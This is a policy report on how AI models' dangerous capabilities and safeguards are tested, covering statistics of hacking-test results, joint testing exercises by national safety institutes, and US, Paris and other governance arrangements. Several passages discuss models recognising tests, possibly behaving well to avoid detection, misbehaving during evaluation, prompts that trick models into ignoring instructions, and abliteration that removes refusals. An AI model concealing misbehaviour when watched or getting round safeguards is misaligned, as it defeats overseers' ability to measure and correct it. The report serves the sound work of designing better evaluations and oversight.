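AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later received a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier one had not completed. A company that tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one, even though both had the same name.

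Suppose a common rule required safeguards for any model that finishes The Last Ones at least half the time. Ten runs would be too few to tell whether either version had reached that threshold. The older version succeeded 3 times, which gives an exact 95 percent interval (roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well) of about 7 to 65 percent. The newer one succeeded 6 times, which gives an interval of about 26 to 88 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, as would the interval for any result from 2 to 8 successes out of 10.

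The gap between the versions may also be due to chance. If they were equally capable and finished 9 of their 20 runs between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 37 percent of the time. The Cooling Tower result is evidence that the newer version is better, but these 20 runs alone don't establish it.

Testers would need about 42 runs of each version to tell a true rate of 30 percent from one of 60 percent. This assumes the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so the 42 runs of each version could use up to 4.2 billion tokens. Telling 50 percent from 60 percent would take about 388 runs of each version.

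Ten runs could be enough with a different threshold. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so the threshold could be whether the model completes the attack at least once. A model that finishes 30 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of doing so in ten runs. Both versions of Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold. Testers could also give credit for partial progress. The older version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Partial credit uses more of the information from each run, but an attack that stops at step 22 may do much less harm than one that takes over the whole network.

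The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. In the Heron example, 7 of 200 attacks got through the rebuilt filter, below the limit of 10 (5 percent). But the exact confidence interval is about 1.4 to 7.1 percent, so the filter's true rate could be above the limit. A filter that lets through 7 percent of attacks would pass the same trial about one time in six. If its developer could run the trial three times and keep the best result, the chance of passing would rise to 42 percent. The rule would therefore have to restrict repeated trials, or allow a new one only after a real change to the filter.

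### What happened when governments tested together

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three published joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The exercises are the best evidence so far on whether a test gives the same result in different countries. The institutes ran them to improve their methods, not to rank models, and treated the scores as rough indications.

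The second exercise compared safeguards in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from eight countries and the European Union. Singapore's institute ran two models whose weights are public, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged the answers, and then people from the institutes graded them too.

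On average, the human graders accepted about 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. When prompts tried to trick the models, results were especially poor in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. More than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and the other languages came from differences in what the models wrote, so graders' opinions explain only a small part of them.

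The judge model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge model had accepted the answer because of the warning. If one country used an automatic judge and another used people, they could disagree about nearly one Japanese answer in five even if they ran the model in the same way.

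Some disagreements came from differences in national law. Canada's institute found that a prompt meant to test misuse of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was invalid in Canada, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Helping somebody copy the poem would be acceptable there but not in a country where it is still protected. National laws on cyberattacks and biological weapons differ much less, so this is a smaller problem for tests in those areas.

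The third exercise tested agents, which brought new sources of error. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part, led by Singapore, in which two models handled tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages. One model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 percent. Automatic judges disagreed with people even more than before, on 15 to 41 percent of tasks. In one case, the judges classified a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

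Many of the failures had nothing to do with dangerous behaviour. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed, so the tool stopped working. For some harmless tasks, the scoring rule counted an agent as failing whether it did harm or just couldn't use its tools. Even in English, which involved no translation, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was bad at the tasks rather than dangerous. Each result also came from a single run of 156 tasks, so a gap of two percentage points was about three tasks.

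The other part, led by the UK, was more encouraging. The British, European Union and Australian teams ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises, ten times each, and varied one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues found that the choice of exercises mattered most. They found no significant effect from changing the instructions or removing a tool, and doubling the budget to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output.

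This suggests that laboratories needn't match every setting exactly, at least for some models. But the settings that matter can change. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. Institutes would have to repeat such checks with new models before relaxing a common rule.

The exercises also provide less evidence about agreement between laboratories than the number of participants suggests. Adan and colleagues point out that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, for example, wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. In the language tests, most institutes translated prompts and graded answers, so the results mainly show how well people in different countries apply the same grading guide. The United States isn't among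 the participants listed for the second or third exercise, although its companies would be the first to face Amodei's common standards.

### Tests that models recognise, memorise or outgrow

Laboratories could all agree and still be wrong, for example if the model recognises the test. In the third joint exercise, an agent invented a fake identity for a social security application and then remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues found at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed aware of the simulation. Sometimes this awareness made an agent look more dangerous than it might be, because it carried out a harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world.

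A more capable model might instead behave well because it suspects it is being tested. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying behaviour. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes that ordinary testing before release can't resolve this, because it would take deep access to a company's internal systems. Realistic tools and tasks make a test harder to recognise, but testers can't easily know whether it is realistic enough.

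A test can also leak into the data on which developers train their models, which is called contamination. Both of the joint exercises above relied mainly on public datasets, and the institutes published the prompts from the second, so developers could train on them by accident or on purpose. Leaks can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. If a model was trained on the answers to a hacking test, its score will be too high, and its developer may have to add unnecessary safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a safeguard test may pass and still help anyone who words the request differently. The second error is more dangerous, so safeguard tests need fresh prompts more than hacking tests do.

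Finally, models can become too capable for a test to measure. AISI says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's shorter suite on every attempt, even with the low token limit. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are now so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims similarly high scores on other tests, with 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, as well as the 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

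A saturated test can still work for a single threshold, since a model that solves all 100 Heron tasks has passed a threshold of 40. But it can't support a second, higher threshold or measure progress between two models that both score 100. It would therefore be no use for Amodei's proposed speed limit.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping the tasks secret makes them harder for developers to rehearse and less likely to end up in training data. ARC Prize does this in part, with a public set of games and a "semi-private" set for official scores. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes. If SWE-bench's tasks had been secret, OpenAI could not have audited them. A company whose model crossed a threshold by one task would want to know whether that task worked, and it would have to trust the people who marked it. This problem is greatest with classified tests, which the US government also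 uses.

Test tasks are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can see every task that testers send. Testers could run the model on their own machines, but the developer would then have to trust them with its weights. A reasonable compromise would let an independent auditor examine all the tasks in confidence and let companies see only the ones they dispute. Testers would then retire those disputed tasks.

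Company secrecy can also limit what test reports disclose. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. A government that relied on such reports could not be sure they were complete.

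Reference runs would help to detect differences between laboratories. Before testing a new model, each laboratory would run an older one whose score was already known. If the result was far from that score, the laboratory would look for a fault in its own set-up. The teams in the hacking part of the third joint exercise did something similar, starting with common settings on two open models. The reference model must never change, so one with public weights is the obvious choice. But results from an open model that can't finish The Last Ones would give little evidence of whether two laboratories would measure a much stronger model alike. Laboratories would also need to repeat the reference run enough times. With only ten runs per laboratory, a set-up that halved the model's success rate from 60 to 30 percent would probably go unnoticed.

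This method works best when laboratories share their harnesses and complete transcripts, so they can find out why two scores differ. But transcripts also reveal the tasks. Institutes could exchange them privately, but then outside researchers couldn't check the comparison. Transcripts may also leave things out, since the harness that raised Astra's score to 99.9 percent preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

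Replacing tasks on a schedule deals with both leaks and saturation, and lets testers publish the old tasks once they are retired. AISI is already building harder simulated networks with active defences, which its current ones lack. But solving 40 tasks on a new test may indicate more or less danger than solving 40 on the old one. Testers would have to run the same models on both and choose a new threshold that matched the old one as closely as possible. They would have to start before the old test was saturated, because they can't match the two scales using models that all score 100 on the old one. While the new tasks stayed secret, a company that had passed the old test but failed the new one could not check whether its model had become more dangerous or the testers had set the new threshold too low.

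## How does the United States government set tests with its developers?

Most of the companies that would have to use a common benchmark are American, and the US government has two ways of testing their models before release. A small office in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with the companies. Under a classified process that began in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough to need a closer look.

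### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration kept the voluntary agreements and told the centre to run unclassified tests for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

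The clearest public example of this work is from late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They measured what the models could do in biology, hacking and software development. Neither institute had the power to delay a release. CAISI still can't make a company hand over a model, supply a copy without its filters or act on the results.

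CAISI is also struggling. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April 2026, but he was gone within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

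According to the same investigation, CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This claim comes from two unnamed former officials, so it is less certain than the vacancy and the missing reports. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention.

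Some people in Washington want to strengthen the centre. OpenAI has asked for more money for it, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a separate service NIST is building, which will grade models in selected areas using exclusive data.

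### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar policy (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). An earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The signed version asks for up to 30 days.

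The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a certain threshold. No other capability counts, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but could not hack would not be covered. The order therefore addresses only one of the four risks for which Amodei wanted mandatory testing.

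The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process. The Department of War acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the NSA administers the benchmarks, though the order makes all three departments responsible for developing and maintaining them. The order gives NIST's director only an advisory role and doesn't mention CAISI.

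The developer of Heron, the invented model that solved 52 of 100 practice break-ins, could ask the government during development whether the model was covered. Officials would test it against a threshold that the developer might never see, because they share their assessments only "as appropriate". If Heron was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" to get Heron next, so that these partners could find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers had the model.

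The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't specify how long the partners would have the model before everyone else.

The company can refuse at every step. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing one. It also doesn't say what happens after a bad result. A score of 52, which makes safeguards compulsory under the Heron rule, only makes early access possible under the order. The developer could hand Heron over for 30 days, let the partners use it and then release it with the filter that failed 23 times out of 200, without breaching the order.

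The head start for defenders is still worth having, and a company would struggle to arrange it alone. It works against hacking because people can repair software, but it would offer much less protection against a model that helps somebody make a poison.

### Rules that only the companies have seen

The order told officials to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". On 4 August, they presented the framework at the White House to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the companies agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

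Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from unnamed sources. They say it covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither condition was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies review the models. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the company's employees have limited access to it. That would restrict internal use, which earlier proposals mostly ignored.

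But the companies were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch as possible. This means the framework would do little to prevent a repeat of the July 2026 attack, which involved an unreleased model. The order does allow earlier checks, because developers can ask about models "under development".

The framework also seems to leave out models with public weights, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. American developers of open models disagree about whether this helps them. They avoid a review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

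In September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warns that sharing rules only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules it must follow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which signed the letter, had already argued that the administration was building a licensing regime behind closed doors, and that it could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

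The usual reply is that the government needs the companies because only they have the technical knowledge. This is a strong argument, since OpenAI found the better settings for ARC-AGI-3 and gave METR a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. An office with $10 million a year will need such help for some time. The companies also say they want clear rules. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane asking for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that lets companies deploy safely and quickly.

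Heron's developer is the best source on which harness brings out Heron's abilities. But it has no special insight into how dangerous a model may be before the public needs protection, or whether the threshold should therefore be 25 tasks or 60, and it has a large financial interest in the answer. The order divides responsibility about right, because it involves developers in designing the framework and leaves the threshold to the NSA's director. However, nobody outside can check whether the companies persuaded the director to set a higher threshold.

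The government could deal with most of this by publishing the definition of a covered model and the steps of the review, and it could still keep the test tasks secret. The coalition asks for little more than that, and it accepts in its letter that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework for national security.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei asked governments to help companies coordinate, Trump and six company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the Biden promises in 2023, did not sign the accord.

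The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord contains four undertakings.

| What each company undertakes | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
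| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed | How much authority the team has over a release |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Who the auditor is, and what methods it uses |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

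The auditor only assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose Heron's developer had designed its filter to stop four in five attacks. The filter let through 23 of 200, so the auditor could approve it. A company with the same filter but a stricter target could fail its audit. Both results would be correct, but a customer couldn't use them to tell which model was safer.

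The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices as their models improve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so if it leads to a shared benchmark, it will probably be through these meetings. The Accord doesn't address whether competition law allows rivals to hold them.

The joint commitment has no legal force of its own. Trump calls it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense to codify the steps "over time". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for leaving it voluntary. The paper argues that companies can change their methods as the technology changes and choose an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and that if something goes wrong, the audit trail would help a court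 tell negligence from an accident. It also repeats a suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise.

That last idea would work better for some promises than others, because it is easy to establish that a company never hired an auditor but much harder to prove that its controls weren't "robust". The Cato Institute itself complains that the Accord doesn't specify when the government may intervene or with what tools.

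### What the administration thinks about slowing down

The Accord does not limit the pace of AI development, although the heads of three of the six companies had proposed or welcomed a limit a few weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance to verify any slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, but under the Accord the companies promise to audit themselves.

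This is consistent with what the administration has said all along. In the opening of Executive Order 14409, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, when the White House presented the Accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December, the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) still described Trump as rejecting fears of losing control over AI and insisting that nobody can put the brakes on it.

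Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a change of direction in the June order and in a national security memorandum that followed four days later. The change was limited. The administration came to accept that the government should see dangerous models early, but not that a company should have to wait because of what the government finds.

### What has happened since October

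On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period runs from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

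A month later, the Justice Department set up a task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as hostile states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so its work has little to do with testing models. CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still has no permanent director. New York has started its own testing programme, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

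The most useful step came in early December, when administration officials met the companies to discuss what to do next. The companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, iDNES.cz reports. The White House said they also wanted the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. The report mentions a single committee, but under the Accord each company appoints its own. If the companies do mean to share one, it could compare their controls, which separate board committees could not do.

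Outsiders can check whether a company meets these dates, but it could meet them all without running any test that its rivals run.

### How much of this is mediation?

The US government clearly does the first of the three jobs a government could do. It has convened the leading companies at least three times since August, and it now has a senior official to continue these meetings.

The NSA's process is probably the closest thing in the United States to a common benchmark, because one authority sets one threshold for every company that takes part. A company that scored above it could not argue that its own framework used a different definition. But the process covers only hacking, companies can stay out, and those with high scores don't have to add safeguards. CAISI can look at more dangers, but its agreements don't give companies a shared threshold, and it lacks the money and leadership to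 do much more.

The US government has not done the third job. Neither the order nor the Accord gives companies a waiver from competition law or guidance on it.

### Could allies use the American tests?

CAISI's tests would be the easier ones to share. They are unclassified, and the joint work with Britain in 2024 showed that two governments can examine the same model before its release. But CAISI has stopped publishing its results, so an ally would now have to get them privately.

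The NSA's benchmark is harder to share. The agency has long exchanged secrets with its counterparts in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and nothing in the order forbids it from sharing the benchmark with them. But the order provides for sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers. Japan, South Korea and every country in the European Union are outside that intelligence partnership, and might have to accept an American verdict without seeing the tasks, the threshold or the number of runs.

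Even a government that trusted the verdict might not be able to use it, because the NSA's threshold is meant to identify models that American officials and defenders should see early. Setting it too low delays a developer by a few weeks at most, and only if the developer agrees to take part. A country that wanted to require safeguards above the threshold, or to block a release, would have reason to set a different one.

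Allies would also miss most of the benefit. The order describes its purpose as an "America First cybersecurity effort", and the hospitals, banks and utilities it is meant to help are American. Unless Washington and the developer chose to include foreign partners, a hospital in Munich would get no time to repair its systems before Heron's release.

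## Which existing international bodies could mediate?

Allies that can't check an American verdict would need a test they had agreed on with others, and someone to write and update it. The closest agreement so far is the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, which governments and developers signed at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The French version is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

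According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had made more specific promises in Seoul two years earlier. But the Seoul commitments bound only companies, while in Paris governments and developers signed the same text and divided the work between them.

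### What the signatories promised

The full text is in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). These are its main commitments.

| Commitment | Who is responsible | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers together | Who writes it |
| Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | All signatories | Who designs the format, and who decides what is sensitive |
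| A public repository, which could hold test methods and results | All signatories | Who hosts it and pays for it |
| Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Developers, under those authorities | Which standards |
| A way to shut models down | Each developer | Which results require a shutdown |
| Reporting of serious incidents | All signatories | Who must tell whom, and how soon |
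| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Each government | Which office receives the complaints |

None of the seven has a deadline or a penalty. Three have an owner that outsiders could hold to account: each developer for its shutdown mechanism, each government for its whistleblower channel, and each national authority for the standards it oversees. The common framework, which matters most for a shared benchmark, is everyone's responsibility, so outsiders could not hold any single owner to account for it.

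Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. BetaKit finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. These are fair complaints, but the lack of sanctions may do less harm than the lack of deadlines and of any statement of who is responsible for each commitment. The Seoul commitments had no sanctions either, and ten of the sixteen original signatories still published a safety framework, because each company knew what it had to produce and by when. The Paris declaration does not specify what signatories must deliver next, or to whom.

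OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have committed to comply strictly with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", but their own government hasn't signed the declaration and sets no compulsory safety threshold for their models. French companies, by contrast, are subject to EU law. An authority could also recognise developers' own frameworks as standards, so companies could comply strictly while using different thresholds, as they could after Seoul.

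Developers also promised to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. Companies that already work with evaluators therefore needn't change anything, and a company that doesn't could argue that it needn't start because its existing arrangements don't include any.

The shutdown commitment is the firmest. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, so it applies to the kind of unreleased model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. However, it covers only operations the developer controls, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. The signatories acknowledge the related danger of abliteration (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but they don't commit to a particular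 remedy. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the text names no international authority with the power to order a shutdown.

OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two main companies in the July incident, both signed the declaration, so the incident is a natural test of its reporting commitment. If it happened again, both would be committed to sharing information in general, but the declaration doesn't specify whether OpenAI should contact Hugging Face or a government first, or how soon. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Diario Huarpe compares the planned reporting system to an aircraft's black box, one that would record instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. Such records would be valuable, but the declaration doesn't require anyone to keep them.

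### How much the standard format could do

The standard format is probably the most useful idea in the declaration and the easiest to carry out. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, had signed, it would publish Heron's score of 52 out of 100 unless it considered the score sensitive. The score alone would help readers very little, because another laboratory could have got 35 with a worse harness. If the form also asked for the harness and the other settings that affect a score, readers could see why the two scores differed. Developers could fill in the form before they agreed on any common test.

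The signatories suggest that the repository could include benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It should hold only methods, results and retired tasks, because live tasks could leak into models' training data.

Even with a good form and a well-run repository, the declaration would set no limit that a score of 52 exceeds. Heron's developer could publish the score, install a shutdown switch, and still release the model with the filter that failed 23 times out of 200.

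### Who signed, and who only attended

The published copies list different signatories. The Dutch government's copy lists nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations.

The Canadian list of six governments is almost certainly correct. The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but Japan has said publicly that it did not sign, and press reports also give six governments. All three took part in the meeting, and somebody seems to have copied the list of participants, since the nine Dutch names are exactly France plus the eight countries whose leaders ABC Color reports as attending.

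The extra company on the Canadian list is Sakana AI, from Japan, which may have joined slightly later. The declaration remains open, but no further government or company appears to have signed by early December. The Canadian text also omits verification, which the French and Dutch copies list among the things that urgently need results. This may only mean that Ottawa published an earlier draft, but the omission is unfortunate.

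Several of the most important participants left without signing, although Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part, but the United States didn't sign. Britain, which has the best-funded AI safety institute of those compared so far, didn't sign either. China, Germany, Italy and South Korea are also missing from the list of signatories. The European Union, which has binding rules for frontier models, had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

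The companies' list has similar gaps, with Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia all absent. Only two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in September, OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed in Paris, and only five of the sixteen that made the original Seoul commitments did. Some of the Paris signatories have little to do with frontier models. For instance, Synthesia makes AI video presenters, and Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images.

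Bahrain's signature also makes it hard to call this an agreement among democracies, since the country is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. This hardly matters for most of the Paris commitments, because a standard form is equally useful whoever fills it in, and the Seoul commitments included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. It would matter if the signatories began to share secret hacking tasks or gave one another access to unreleased models. Amodei's plan separates democracies from authoritarian states partly because the two may become military rivals. The declaration doesn't make that separation, which is necessary when governments share secrets.

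Some of the absent governments signed a different AI agreement the same month. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* describes the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States, Japan, Britain, South Korea, India, Australia and four other countries adopted about a week after the Paris meeting. None of the six Paris governments was among those ten, though Washington expected the Netherlands to join. The declaration aims to protect AI technology and its supply chains from hostile states, and doesn't provide for safety tests. Washington can therefore assemble a larger group when the subject is security against China, though two of that group's members, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, aren't democracies.

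### The International Network

The Paris signatories name only one body that might do the technical work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

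The Network is the only candidate whose members test advanced AI models themselves. Its main outputs so far are the three joint testing exercises, which revealed faults in translation, scoring and automatic judging that a common benchmark would have to avoid. Anyone writing the Heron test would do well to consult the people who ran those exercises first.

The Network has little to offer beyond what its members contribute, though. Each government funds its own institute, and some institutes, like the American one, are short of money. The Network also has no general right to see companies' models. Its members see unreleased models only under their own agreements with developers, so if OpenAI shared a model with the British institute in confidence, the institute couldn't simply pass it on to Kenya or France.

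The wording in Paris was also cautious. The signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks can play in making methods and results more comparable. They didn't ask the Network to write the common framework, although it could. They may not be in a position to ask, since only two of the six governments that signed, Canada and France, were among the Network's ten original members.

Britain could help close this gap. According to Libnanews (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting, even though his government didn't sign. British staff could draft a common test and invite the other institutes to try it. But the test would then depend on British staff and money, and therefore on the British government's continued interest.

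### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 fits Amodei's description of the participants best. Its members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) are all democracies and include the home countries of nearly all the leading developers outside China. The European Union also takes part. Political leaders and heads of AI companies met at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, and ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of those talks.

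The G7 can also move quickly. It produced the Hiroshima code in about five months, from May to October 2023. But the group has no permanent staff, so it left the follow-up to the OECD, which released its reporting framework more than fifteen months after the code.

Of the G7 members, only France and Canada signed the Paris text five months after Evian, which suggests that the group as a whole isn't ready to endorse even these loose commitments. Agreement may be harder still in 2027, because by the usual rotation the United States will take over the presidency and the Trump administration would set the agenda. It might well support sharing information about hacking, in line with its June order, but it has given no sign that it wants an international threshold at which American companies must delay a release.

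Unlike the G7, the OECD has about forty member countries, a permanent staff in Paris, and long experience of getting governments to report in the same format. The United States and five of the six Paris governments are members. The OECD already runs the questionnaire for the Hiroshima code and a public monitor of AI incidents, drawn mainly from news reports. It could therefore host the repository and design the standard forms without waiting for a new institution.

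However, the OECD would be a poor judge of Heron because it doesn't run tests on frontier models. If a developer entered 35 on a form when a better harness would have produced 52, the OECD's staff would have no independent way to notice.

Unlike the G7 or the Network, the OECD can adopt decisions that legally bind its members. But members take these decisions by consensus, and a member that abstains isn't bound. If the United States abstained from a decision on frontier models, the decision wouldn't apply to the country with the most frontier developers, and many of the countries it did bind would have none.

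### ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for products such as screw threads and medical devices. They have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government. In the final stages, a draft generally needs support from two-thirds of the participating members and no more than a quarter of all votes against it, so no single country has a veto.

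This procedure gives a standard a legitimacy that a few companies meeting in private couldn't provide, but it usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Models went from beginner-level hacking to Mythos Preview's attack on a whole simulated network in two years, so a committee might still be voting on tasks that had already become too easy for new models.

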